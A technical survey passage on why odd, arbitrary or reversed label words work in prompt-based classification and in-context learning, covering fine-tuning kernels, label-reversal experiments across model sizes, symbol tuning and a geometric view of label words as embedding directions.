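
RoBERTa performs worst with reversed label words, while ELECTRA performs worst with arbitrary ones. ELECTRA's results for "dog / cat" have standard deviations of seven to eight points, so the gap between its arbitrary and reversed results is convincing only when the label words come after the review. Li and colleagues tested "dog / cat" but not "cat / dog", so their results don't show whether RoBERTa favours "cat".

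Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel's results for RoBERTa-base include a similar exception. On all four two-class sentiment datasets, where mismatching the words means reversing them, mismatched words beat new random tokens by two to three points. This may be because the scores of "great" and "terrible" respond strongly to sentiment, even when the words are reversed, while the scores of "dog" or a new token barely respond. Reversing a strong response through training may sometimes be easier than creating a new one.

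### When the model stays close to its starting point

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) investigated why fine-tuning hundreds of millions of weights on a few dozen examples doesn't just make the model memorise them. They proposed that the weights often move so little that the model's output changes almost linearly with them. One can then write down how the starting scores affect the final answer.

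For a task with two classes, let $f(x)$ be the score of the positive label word minus that of the negative one for text $x$, and let $f_0(x)$ be the same difference before training. If the linear approximation holds, training on examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with ordinary gradient descent gives

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \nabla f_0(x) \cdot \nabla f_0(x_i)$$

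Here $\nabla f_0(x)$ lists how fast the output for $x$ changes as each weight changes. The function $K$, called a kernel, is therefore large when a weight change that affects the output for $x_i$ also affects the output for $x$. The numbers $c_i$ depend on the labels and the course of training. For Adam, a more common training method, Malladi and colleagues derived a similar kernel that uses the signs of the gradients.

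Swapping the label words reverses the sign of $f_0$ for every text. It leaves $K$ unchanged, because both gradients in the product change sign. Within this approximation, the order of two label words can affect the result only through their starting scores. Researchers could therefore check the supposed preference for "cat" by scoring both words on the test reviews before training. If the difference in scores is unrelated to sentiment, neither order should have an advantage on average.

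The formula also shows why poor initial predictions can persist after training. If a new review has little in common with the training examples, every $K(x, x_i)$ is small, and the answer depends mostly on $f_0(x)$. The answer will then usually be right with "great / terrible", a guess with unrelated words, and wrong with "terrible / great".

Malladi and colleagues tested when the approximation holds by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with hand-picked label words. They checked whether a classifier built from the kernel scored at least 90 per cent as high as the fine-tuned model, whether the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. They set these thresholds by hand, and eight of the 14 tasks met them consistently. The table compares accuracy on some of the tasks.

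| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 examples per class | Kernel, 16 examples | Fine-tuned, 64 examples | Kernel, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subj | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

On SST-2 and Subj, the kernel does about as well as fine-tuning. On SNLI, the task for which LM-BFF's search returned "Hi", it trails fine-tuning by eight points with 16 examples per class and by twelve with 64. Fine-tuning evidently changes the model more on this task, so the label words' starting scores may influence the final classifier less.

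Malladi and colleagues also proved a theorem about when the approximation should hold. It assumes that, with a suitable prompt, the model would come ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning as it was made wider. Fine-tuning then needs only small changes to the model. "Cat" and "dog" do not meet this condition, because even a perfect predictor of missing words would not favor "cat" after good reviews and "dog" after bad ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such words, but this doesn't mean that they need large changes.

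They suggested that MNLI and SNLI are exceptions because "Maybe" links two unrelated sentences ungrammatically, and that TREC is an exception because its template is only a colon. Their own results fit this explanation loosely. The kernel works poorly on SNLI and MNLI, although RoBERTa does much better than chance on both before training. The kernel matches fine-tuning on Subj, where RoBERTa starts close to chance with the label words "subjective" and "objective". The Subj result favours the view that fine-tuning can teach almost any label word, since small changes were enough even though the words' starting scores were of little use.

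### Words that work with little or no training

The label words that LM-BFF's search found seem to work better than random ones, which suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why odd label words work. On MNLI, Schick and colleagues' random words trailed hand-picked ones by 15 points with 50 examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LM-BFF's words trailed hand-picked ones by less than four points with 48 examples. This is the nearest available comparison, but the training methods differed, and neither study compared random and searched words under identical conditions with LM-BFF's procedure. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the weak link that LM-BFF's words already had with the classes before fine-tuning.

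Fine-tuning cannot explain AutoPrompt's label words, because BERT could use "##found" and the other words to identify entailment better than chance without any change to its weights. Some larger models can also use arbitrary labels without weight updates when the prompt includes examples.

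## Arbitrary and reversed labels given as examples in the prompt

In-context learning leaves the model's weights fixed, so if a prompt labels favourable reviews "cat" and unfavourable ones "dog", the model can learn what those words stand for only from the examples. Only some models manage this. Early studies seemed to disagree about how much the labels matter, partly because random, reversed and unrelated labels test different abilities.

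### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways in which a model can use examples. In task recognition, it identifies a familiar task from the kinds of text and labels in the prompt, then relies on what it learned in its original training. Which text had which label makes no difference. For a new text $x$ and examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)$,

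$$p(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A model can recognise a task from the texts and labels without using how they are paired. In task learning, it uses the pairing to learn a new link between texts and labels. Recognition is enough for film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", but if the labels are "cat" and "dog", the model has to learn which label goes with which kind of review.

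The distinction between the two is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might connect a new label to a concept it already has, so that "cat" becomes another name for "positive". They call this an advanced form of recognition. Such a connection would still be enough to make an arbitrary label word work.

Other researchers have found signs that the two abilities are distinct. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the abilities compete during pre-training, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links them to different parts of the network. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested for learning by replacing some words in the input texts with unrelated ones. Models did better when the replacements followed a reversible code than when they did not, so the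 models must have worked out part of the code from the prompt.

### Four examples with swapped labels

Suppose a prompt contains these four invented reviews, with "positive" and "negative" swapped:

| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | negative |
| Dull and far too long. | positive |
| The best cast of the year. | negative |
| I walked out after an hour. | positive |

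The model then has to label two new reviews. Its answers depend on how it uses the examples:

| What the model does | "A warm, funny film." | "A tedious mess." | Accuracy on the true labels | Agreement with the swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the task and ignores the pairing | positive | negative | 100% | 0% |
| Learns the swapped mapping | negative | positive | 0% | 100% |
| Repeats the last label | positive | positive | 50% | 50% |
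| Prefers "negative" whatever the text | negative | negative | 50% | 50% |

A score of 50 per cent could therefore mean that the model is mixing two mappings or that it is giving every text the same answer.

A simple calculation shows why four examples might not be enough. Suppose the model starts with probability $\pi$ that the words have their usual meanings and $1 - \pi$ that someone has swapped them, and allows for a proportion $\epsilon$ of mislabelled examples. If $a$ examples fit the usual meanings and $d$ fit the swapped ones, Bayes' rule gives

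$$\frac{P(\text{usual})}{P(\text{swapped})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)^{a-d}$$

With $\pi = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, each example changes the odds by a factor of four. For "cat" and "dog", the two mappings are equally likely before any examples, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

| Labels in the prompt | Starting odds | After four examples | After eight examples |
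|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 999 to 1 for the usual meanings | 4 to 1 for the usual meanings | 66 to 1 for the swapped meanings |
| Random, half of them correct | 999 to 1 for the usual meanings | 999 to 1 for the usual meanings | 999 to 1 for the usual meanings |
| "cat" and "dog", used consistently | 1 to 1 | 256 to 1 for the mapping shown | 65,536 to 1 for the mapping shown |

The numbers are invented, and real models may not combine evidence this way. But the calculation predicts that random labels will do little harm, unrelated words will be fairly easy to learn, and swapped labels will need the most examples.

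### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels with randomly drawn ones lowered scores by only zero to five points, which matches the prediction about random labels. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. They used each model in two ways, scoring either the label after the text ("direct") or the text after the label ("channel").

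Min and colleagues concluded that the models made little use of the pairing between inputs and labels. Results with random labels are weak evidence for this, because in a two-class task about half of the labels are still correct. The examples then favour neither the usual mapping nor the reversed one, so even a model that could learn a new mapping would have no evidence for it. Labels that are always wrong are a stronger test. They lowered the score of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by nearly ten points on classification tasks, though it still did significantly better than with no examples.

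The same study also used random English words as labels. Direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the real set. Min and colleagues paired the words with the texts at random, so the models had no mapping to learn, and the result isn't evidence against arbitrary label words. It shows that a model benefits from seeing which labels are available.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) measured how strongly examples determine which words a model is likely to give as answers. In one test, the models had to name an animal (dog, cat, bird or fish) from a description. With no examples, Pythia-1B gave the correct word a probability below 0.1 per cent, yet it ranked that word above the other three 80 per cent of the time. Eight examples raised the probability to 33 per cent, while accuracy stayed about the same at 78 per cent. The examples made the label words likely answers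 but did not help the model choose among them.

Liu then labelled the examples with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", assigned at random. Four models gave these words a combined probability of 42 to 67 per cent and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu inferred that models treat the labels shown as a complete list of possible answers. This inference is too strong for ordinary words, because when the examples used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" a probability of 41 per cent on descriptions of dogs.

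### Reversed and unrelated labels in larger models

To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any description of the task. They had noticed that even "0" is associated with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the labels to classes for every prompt. The fine-tuning experiment with "cat" and "dog" lacked this precaution.

The study tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, which let a model recognize the task but not learn the labels from the examples, scores hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was already about ten points above guessing. With abstract labels, such as numbers, small models improved little as examples were added, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did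 as well with numbers as with the real labels. The gains were smaller on natural language inference than on sentiment.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also tested reversed labels, with 16 examples per class. The study measured accuracy on the true labels, so a model that fully learned the reversal would score close to zero. Across six two-class tasks, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. The average for PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31 per cent. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50 per cent.

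With reversed labels, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent but no further, although the same model had learned to use numbers as labels in Pan and colleagues' tests. This suggests that learning a new meaning for a word is easier than overriding an old one, as the calculation predicts.

Wei and colleagues tested unrelated labels using "foo" and "bar", which lowered the scores of small models much more than those of large ones. Task difficulty also mattered, as it did in fine-tuning. On RTE, the two-class inference task, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well above chance only with 540 billion. On easier tasks such as SST-2, even small models could beat chance with few examples.

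Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on tasks written as instructions. It learned to use "foo" and "bar" as labels better than PaLM did, and the smallest version gained almost ten points, but no version's accuracy fell below chance with reversed labels. Instruction training apparently strengthened the model's reliance on the words' usual meanings more than its ability to learn from examples. Text-davinci-002 is an exception, since it also had instruction training but followed reversed labels better than any PaLM model. The reason is unclear because OpenAI had not published the model's size or full details of its training.

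*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. The models were usually still significantly worse at predicting reversed labels than ordinary ones. More examples help, but they may not remove the effect of a word's usual meaning.

### Training models on arbitrary labels

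If models learn arbitrary labels poorly because they have had little practice, training should help. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tests this by fine-tuning Flan-PaLM on prompts whose examples have arbitrary symbols as labels. This is meant to make the model rely on the examples when it is given a new task. The figures are average scores on the test tasks, where random guessing gives 42.4.

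| Model | Relevant labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| the same, symbol-tuned | 57.6 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 74.3 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| the same, symbol-tuned | 75.5 | 71.4 | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 82.2 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| the same, symbol-tuned | 84.4 | 80.0 | 63.6 |

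Before symbol tuning, the smallest model does no better than guessing when the prompt includes instructions but the labels are unrelated to the task. Symbol tuning raises its score by 16 points. It also makes the 62-billion-parameter model perform as well as an ordinary model almost nine times its size. More instruction training instead of symbol tuning adds only two to three points in this setting, so the gain comes from practice with arbitrary labels. However, symbol tuning lowers the smallest model's score on relevant labels by six points.

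### Newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn reversed labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every experiment. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible because reversal always changes the label. Even a model that learned the reversal perfectly would therefore score zero.

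The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more informative. These are percentages of true labels predicted on SST-2:

| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 reversed example | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
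| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

In a two-class task, every recognisable wrong answer matches the reversed label. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B therefore followed the reversal 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent if it had learned the reversal fully. All eight models were still moving towards the reversed labels as the number of examples rose from four to eight, so the experiment used too few examples to show a limit.

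The prompts also worked against the reversal, because each began with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which the reversed examples then contradicted. Wei and colleagues had used four times as many examples on two-class tasks, in a plain input-and-output format. Krishna Kumar's results do fit their finding on instruction training, since the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed reversed labels more often than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-class tasks.

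Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, tested prompts with more than eight examples. They used language models to detect online promotion of illegal goods and services, and compared kinds of label words on one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In separating illicit from benign texts, the model did poorly with swapped labels and abstract ones (0 and 1, or A and B) when the prompt had fewer than 16 examples. With 32 or more, it did as well as with ordinary labels, or slightly better. In Krishna Kumar's tests, a version of the same model mostly didn't follow eight reversed examples. The number of examples probably accounts for much of the difference between the results, although the tasks and prompts also differed.

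With 13 classes, such as "gambling" and "weapon", meaningful labels performed much better than abstract ones at every number of examples. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning many arbitrary links at once. Another reason could be that each class had fewer examples. In the two-class task, abstract labels matched meaningful ones at 16 examples per class, but even 128 examples spread over 13 classes would give fewer than ten per class. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues also credit meaningful labels with keeping false alarms at 8 per cent instead of 42, but that comparison was with no labels rather than with abstract ones.

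In other studies from 2025, how well models learned reversed labels depended on the test. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that a model learned reversed labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, examples alone worked badly when "Yes" and "No" were swapped in a navigation puzzle, and fine-tuning worked much better.

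*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counts an answer as right if it matches the reversed label. It concludes that every model tested could learn the reversal, including some with little more than a billion parameters, because scores rose as examples were added. But a model could go from matching 10 per cent of reversed labels to 45 per cent and still follow the usual meanings more often.

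The newer results qualify the older claim that only very large models can override a word's meaning, since an eight-billion-parameter model now does so part of the time when given eight examples. They don't show how the largest current models behave, because the models that Krishna Kumar, Liu, and Wu and colleagues tested for this all have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

### What carries over to masked language models

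Most of these models predict the next word, while RoBERTa fills in blanks. LLaDA and iLLaDA are closer to RoBERTa because they are diffusion language models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. Each has eight billion parameters. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) compared them with two next-word models, using 20 pairs of label words. The table shows how often each model answered with the first word of the pair, which stood for favourable, when classifying film reviews with eight examples in the prompt. Half of the reviews were favourable.

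| Label words | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| kind / cruel | 100% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| large / small | 100% | 62% | 51% | 97% | 48% |

The labels "strong" and "weak" worked in all five models. With the more natural labels "positive" and "negative", four of the five labelled nearly every review positive. That failure may be specific to the prompt used, because a close relative of the Llama model scored 92.5 per cent on the same dataset when Krishna Kumar tested it with the labels POS and NEG.

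In 33 of 45 failing combinations of model and word pair, the model already scored the same word higher when the prompt contained no examples. When Guo and Yuan subtracted the average gap between the two words' scores over all the test texts, accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases where scores from a single pass had collapsed. In those 36 cases, the scores still distinguished the classes, but a constant preference for one word had hidden the difference. Words that start with similar scores therefore keep their advantage when the prompt contains examples, both in models that fill blanks and in those that predict the next word.

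RoBERTa-large probably cannot learn a new label mapping from examples in the prompt. It is about the size of the smallest models in Pan and colleagues' tests, which recognised tasks but barely learned abstract labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, examples in the prompt added little or nothing to RoBERTa-large's accuracy, though it learned even reversed labels when fine-tuned.

Nor can learning from the prompt explain why LM-BFF's search chose "Hi", since the search's zero-shot test put no labelled examples in the prompt.

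## The view that a label word is only a direction in the model's vector space

A classifier chooses between the label words "cat" and "dog" by subtracting one dot product from another. On this view, two label words work if the difference between their output embeddings points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the two classes' mask vectors. The words' meanings matter only through their effect on those embeddings.

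### The decision rule

Let word $a$ stand for the positive class and word $b$ for the negative one. From the formula for a word's score,

$$s(a) - s(b) = (\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b) \cdot \mathbf{h} + c = \mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{h} + c$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between the output embeddings and $c$ is the first word's bias minus the second's. The classifier answers "positive" when the total is above zero.

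Adding the same vector to both embeddings doesn't change the classification, because the classifier uses only the difference between them. "Cat" and "dog" are both common nouns for pets, so anything their embeddings share for that reason cancels out. With three label words, the classifier uses two such differences, so nobody can judge "Hi" without also considering "Watch" and "Worse".

Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$ be the average mask vectors of positive and negative reviews. In a frozen model, "cat" acts as the more positive word if

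$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{cat}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{dog}}) \cdot (\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-) > 0$$

This number is almost never exactly zero, so one of the two words will be more positive than the other. The same is true of "table" and "chair". But the preference may be too weak to classify reviews.

That depends on where the cut-off lies and how much the score gap varies within a class. If $c$ is too large or too small, every review gets the same answer. Suppose that $c$ puts the cut-off halfway between the two classes' average gaps, and that the gaps in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The accuracy is then

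$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. If the average gaps are one standard deviation apart, accuracy is 69 per cent. If they are two apart, it is 84 per cent.

### An unrelated pair that beats the obvious one

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers and there are no biases. The first number reflects whether the review is favourable, and the second reflects something else, such as how formal it is. The output embeddings are (3, 2) for "great", (1, 0) for "terrible", (2, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "dog". Subtracting the second word's embedding from the first's gives (2, 2) for the obvious pair and (1, 0) for the animals.

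| Review | Mask vector | "great" minus "terrible" | "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable, formal | (1, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| favourable, informal | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| unfavourable, slightly formal | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| unfavourable, slightly informal | (−1, −0.5) | −3 | −1 |

"Great" and "terrible" respond twice as strongly to the class as "cat" and "dog" do, with average gaps of 2 and −2 compared with 1 and −1. But they also respond to formality, so they get the second review wrong, while "cat" and "dog" get all four right.

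Moving the cut-off would not fix the obvious pair, because the second review's gap of −2 lies between the gaps of the two unfavourable reviews. The fault is in the direction, so correcting for how common the words are, as Holtzman and colleagues did, would not remove it.

### How many pairs line up by chance

RoBERTa-large has about 50,000 output embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. At most 1,024 of them can be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Apart from biases, the scores of 1,024 suitably chosen words therefore determine the scores of all the rest. The model cannot change one word's score without changing others, and some words' scores will change with the input's sentiment for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

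A rough calculation shows how useful such accidents could be. Suppose that the differences between embeddings point in random directions, that reviews of the same class vary equally in every direction, and that the best direction would classify 99.9 per cent of reviews correctly. The cosine of two directions is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at right angles. If the difference between a pair's embeddings has a cosine of $r$ with the class difference, the pair's accuracy with the best cut-off is $\Phi(3r)$.

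| Cosine with the class difference | Expected number among 2.5 billion ordered pairs | Accuracy at that cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | 137 million | 56% |
| 0.10 or more | 1.7 million | 62% |
| 0.15 or more | 1,800 | 67% |
| 0.20 or more | 0.1 | 73% |

Chance produces many weak alignments but few strong ones. If the directions were random, the best of the 10,000 pairs that LM-BFF's shortlist allows would reach about 64 per cent accuracy. A weak link, such as the one between LM-BFF's words and MNLI's classes before fine-tuning, could therefore be due to chance. The 83.6 per cent that "great" and "terrible" score on film reviews would need a cosine of about 0.33, which random directions would almost never produce.

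Real vectors are not random, and they may vary mainly along far fewer than 1,024 dimensions. With 100 dimensions, nearly three million pairs would reach a cosine of 0.3 by chance, which is enough for about 82 per cent accuracy. The number of odd pairs that work well therefore depends on how RoBERTa's vectors are spread out, not only on how many dimensions they have.

### AutoPrompt's words as points along a probe's direction

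AutoPrompt's label search, which applies a classifier trained on mask vectors to output embeddings, fits this view closely. With two classes, the classifier's preference for a word $v$ is

$$(\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2) \cdot \mathbf{w}_v + \text{constant}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ are the weights learned for the classes. The search returns the words whose embeddings extend furthest along $\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2$. With three classes, "##found" is likewise one of the vocabulary entries that extend furthest towards entailment and away from the other two classes. A direction needn't have a sensible word at its end.

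Shin and colleagues supported this step with the intuition that if a word's embedding and a class's weights both have large dot products with a mask vector, they should have a large dot product with each other. This often holds but isn't guaranteed. For example, an embedding of (1, 0) and class weights of (0, 1) each have a dot product of 1 with the mask vector (1, 1), but their dot product with each other is 0.

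Even a well-chosen word's embedding lies only partly along the probe's direction. The rest is a component perpendicular to that direction, which in 1,024 dimensions is usually much longer than the part along it. This perpendicular component adds variation to the word's score that may have nothing to do with the class. It differs between words, so using several words lets some of this variation average out. That may be why AutoPrompt gained so much from using three label words per class instead of one.

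AutoPrompt's words scored about six points lower than linear probes with BERT, and four points lower with RoBERTa, at separating entailment from contradiction. A loss like this would be expected from replacing an ideal direction with the nearest words. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the probes used the average of all the tokens' vectors instead of the mask vector, and AutoPrompt had trigger tokens.

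### Replacing words with learned vectors

If a label word is only a direction, one could drop the word and learn the direction. Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) did this with RoBERTa-large in *WARP*. They kept the model's weights frozen and trained one vector per class to replace a label word's output embedding. They could also add trainable vectors to the input in place of a template's words. They trained on the full datasets. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

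| Task | New layer on averaged vectors, model frozen | Learned class vectors, model frozen | The same with 20 learned input vectors | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| QNLI | 78.1 | 78.8 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| MNLI | 64.2 | 70.9 | 88.2 | 90.2 |

Label words are a special case of class vectors, so the second column of figures shows roughly the highest accuracy that any label words could reach with the same bare template and a frozen model. Changing the input raises accuracy on MNLI by another 17 points because it changes the mask vectors, and even a good direction can only pick out differences that those vectors already contain.

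Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each learned vector. For MNLI, the closest entries were "categories" for entailment, "gomery" for neutral and "Unless" for contradiction. For film reviews, they were "important" for positive and "defective" for negative, and for QNLI they included "470". Odd words appeared because every direction has a nearest word. No search had chosen any of these words, and the classifier never used them.

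The list omits the cosines, so "gomery" might be close to its vector or just less distant than the other entries. For a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the nearest of 50,000 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.13. The sensible results, "Unless" and "defective", are harder to explain as words that were merely the least distant.

#### Learning a direction from very few examples

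Learned directions do badly when data is scarce. In *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared WARP's class vectors with "prototypes", which are trained central points, one for each class. They map each mask vector to 128 numbers and train the prototypes so that texts lie close to their own class's prototype and far from the others. The method assigns a new text to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity with the text's mapped vector. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, averaged over three runs.

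| What stands for each class | AG's News, 1 example per class | AG's News, 16 examples | Yahoo, 1 example | Yahoo, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked words | 76.7 | 84.7 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
| PETAL's words | 41.5 | 83.4 | 27.4 | 59.7 |
| WARP's class vectors, random start | 49.8 | 80.6 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| Prototypes | 64.2 | 84.5 | 36.1 | 64.4 |

With one example per class, hand-picked words score more than 12 points higher than the best learned directions, but prototypes match or beat them with 16 examples per class. So a sensible word supplies a direction that would otherwise take a dozen or so examples to learn. Calling the word "only" a direction correctly describes how the classifier uses it but leaves out how much pretraining contributed to that direction.

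Wei, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Knowledge from Pretrained Language Models for Prototypical Prompt Verbalizer*, tested this more directly. They took unlabelled sentences containing a class's name, added a phrase such as "In this sentence, sports means ____," and used the resulting mask vectors to set each prototype's starting position. With one labelled example per class, this raised accuracy from 57.1 to 74.3 per cent on AG's News and from 61.1 to 94.2 per cent on DBpedia. Using ordinary label words gave 77.7 and 94.0 per cent. The class name was therefore useful as a starting point, even though the final classifier compared texts with prototypes rather than with words.

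Adding words whose vectors lie near that of a good label word can also help. In *Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues (2024) supplemented each class name with its 15 nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space. With 32 labelled examples, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 75.4 to 78.3 per cent, but with 128 examples the gain was only 0.4 points. Neighbours in this space tend to be related in meaning, so the result fits both a geometric and a semantic explanation.

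*Effective Structured Prompting by Meta-Learning and Representative Verbalizer* (2023) criticises WARP because, in a two-dimensional plot, its class vectors don't lie among the mask vectors of their own classes. But WARP's decision rule doesn't require them to. Adding the same vector to all the class vectors could move them far from every text's mask vector without changing any answer.

### Better directions than the label words give

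Learned directions also help in models that receive labelled examples in the prompt. Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, kept such models frozen and classified texts without using the label words' scores. They averaged the model's final vectors for 16 labelled texts per class, then assigned each new text to the class with the nearest average.

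This rule has the same form as comparing two label words. For final vector $\mathbf{h}$ and class averages $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$,

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-\|^2 - \|\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_+\|^2 = 2(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-) \cdot \mathbf{h} + \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_-\|^2 - \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_+\|^2$$

The text is classified as positive if the total is above zero. The difference between the class averages replaces the difference between two output embeddings, and the last two terms set the cut-off.

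Cho and colleagues tested six models, with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters, on ten datasets. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which weight every class equally, for the smallest model, GPT2-XL, with no examples in the prompt. The middle column uses a correction that subtracts each label word's average probability, which moves the cut-off but keeps the direction.

| Dataset | Label words | Label words, cut-off corrected | Nearest class average |
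|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 16.5 | 42.6 | 82.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 34.2 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| RTE | 48.3 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Average of ten datasets | 23.3 | 40.9 | 49.2 |

On news topics, correcting the cut-off adds 26 points and changing the direction adds another 39. On film reviews, the corrected words "positive" and "negative" do better than the class averages, so a word pair can give a better direction than 32 labelled examples. No method performs well on RTE, either because GPT2-XL's vectors hold little information about entailment or because neither kind of direction captures it.

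Cho and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that almost any direction should separate the classes "to some extent" because texts of the same class cluster together. They did not test this with arbitrary words. The calculation with random directions is consistent with their suggestion but shows that the separation may be very small.

They also reused class averages from one dataset on another with the same three labels, using OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. On restaurant and laptop reviews, each dataset's own averages raised scores by 37 to 39 points. Swapping the averages between these two datasets still raised scores by 21 to 29 points, but other swaps, involving financial news and tweets, raised them by less than ten. The direction from negative to positive evidently differs between kinds of text, so an arbitrary pair of label words that lines up with it on film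 reviews may not do so on tweets.

### Tokens whose scores rise together

In one example of subliminal learning, a model prompted to like owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists comes to prefer owls too. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of seemingly unrelated tokens such as "087". They called such tokens entangled and proposed that entanglement carries the preference from one model to the other. According to a follow-up forum post, *Was it owl a dream*, they attributed entanglement to the model's internal vectors having fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens.

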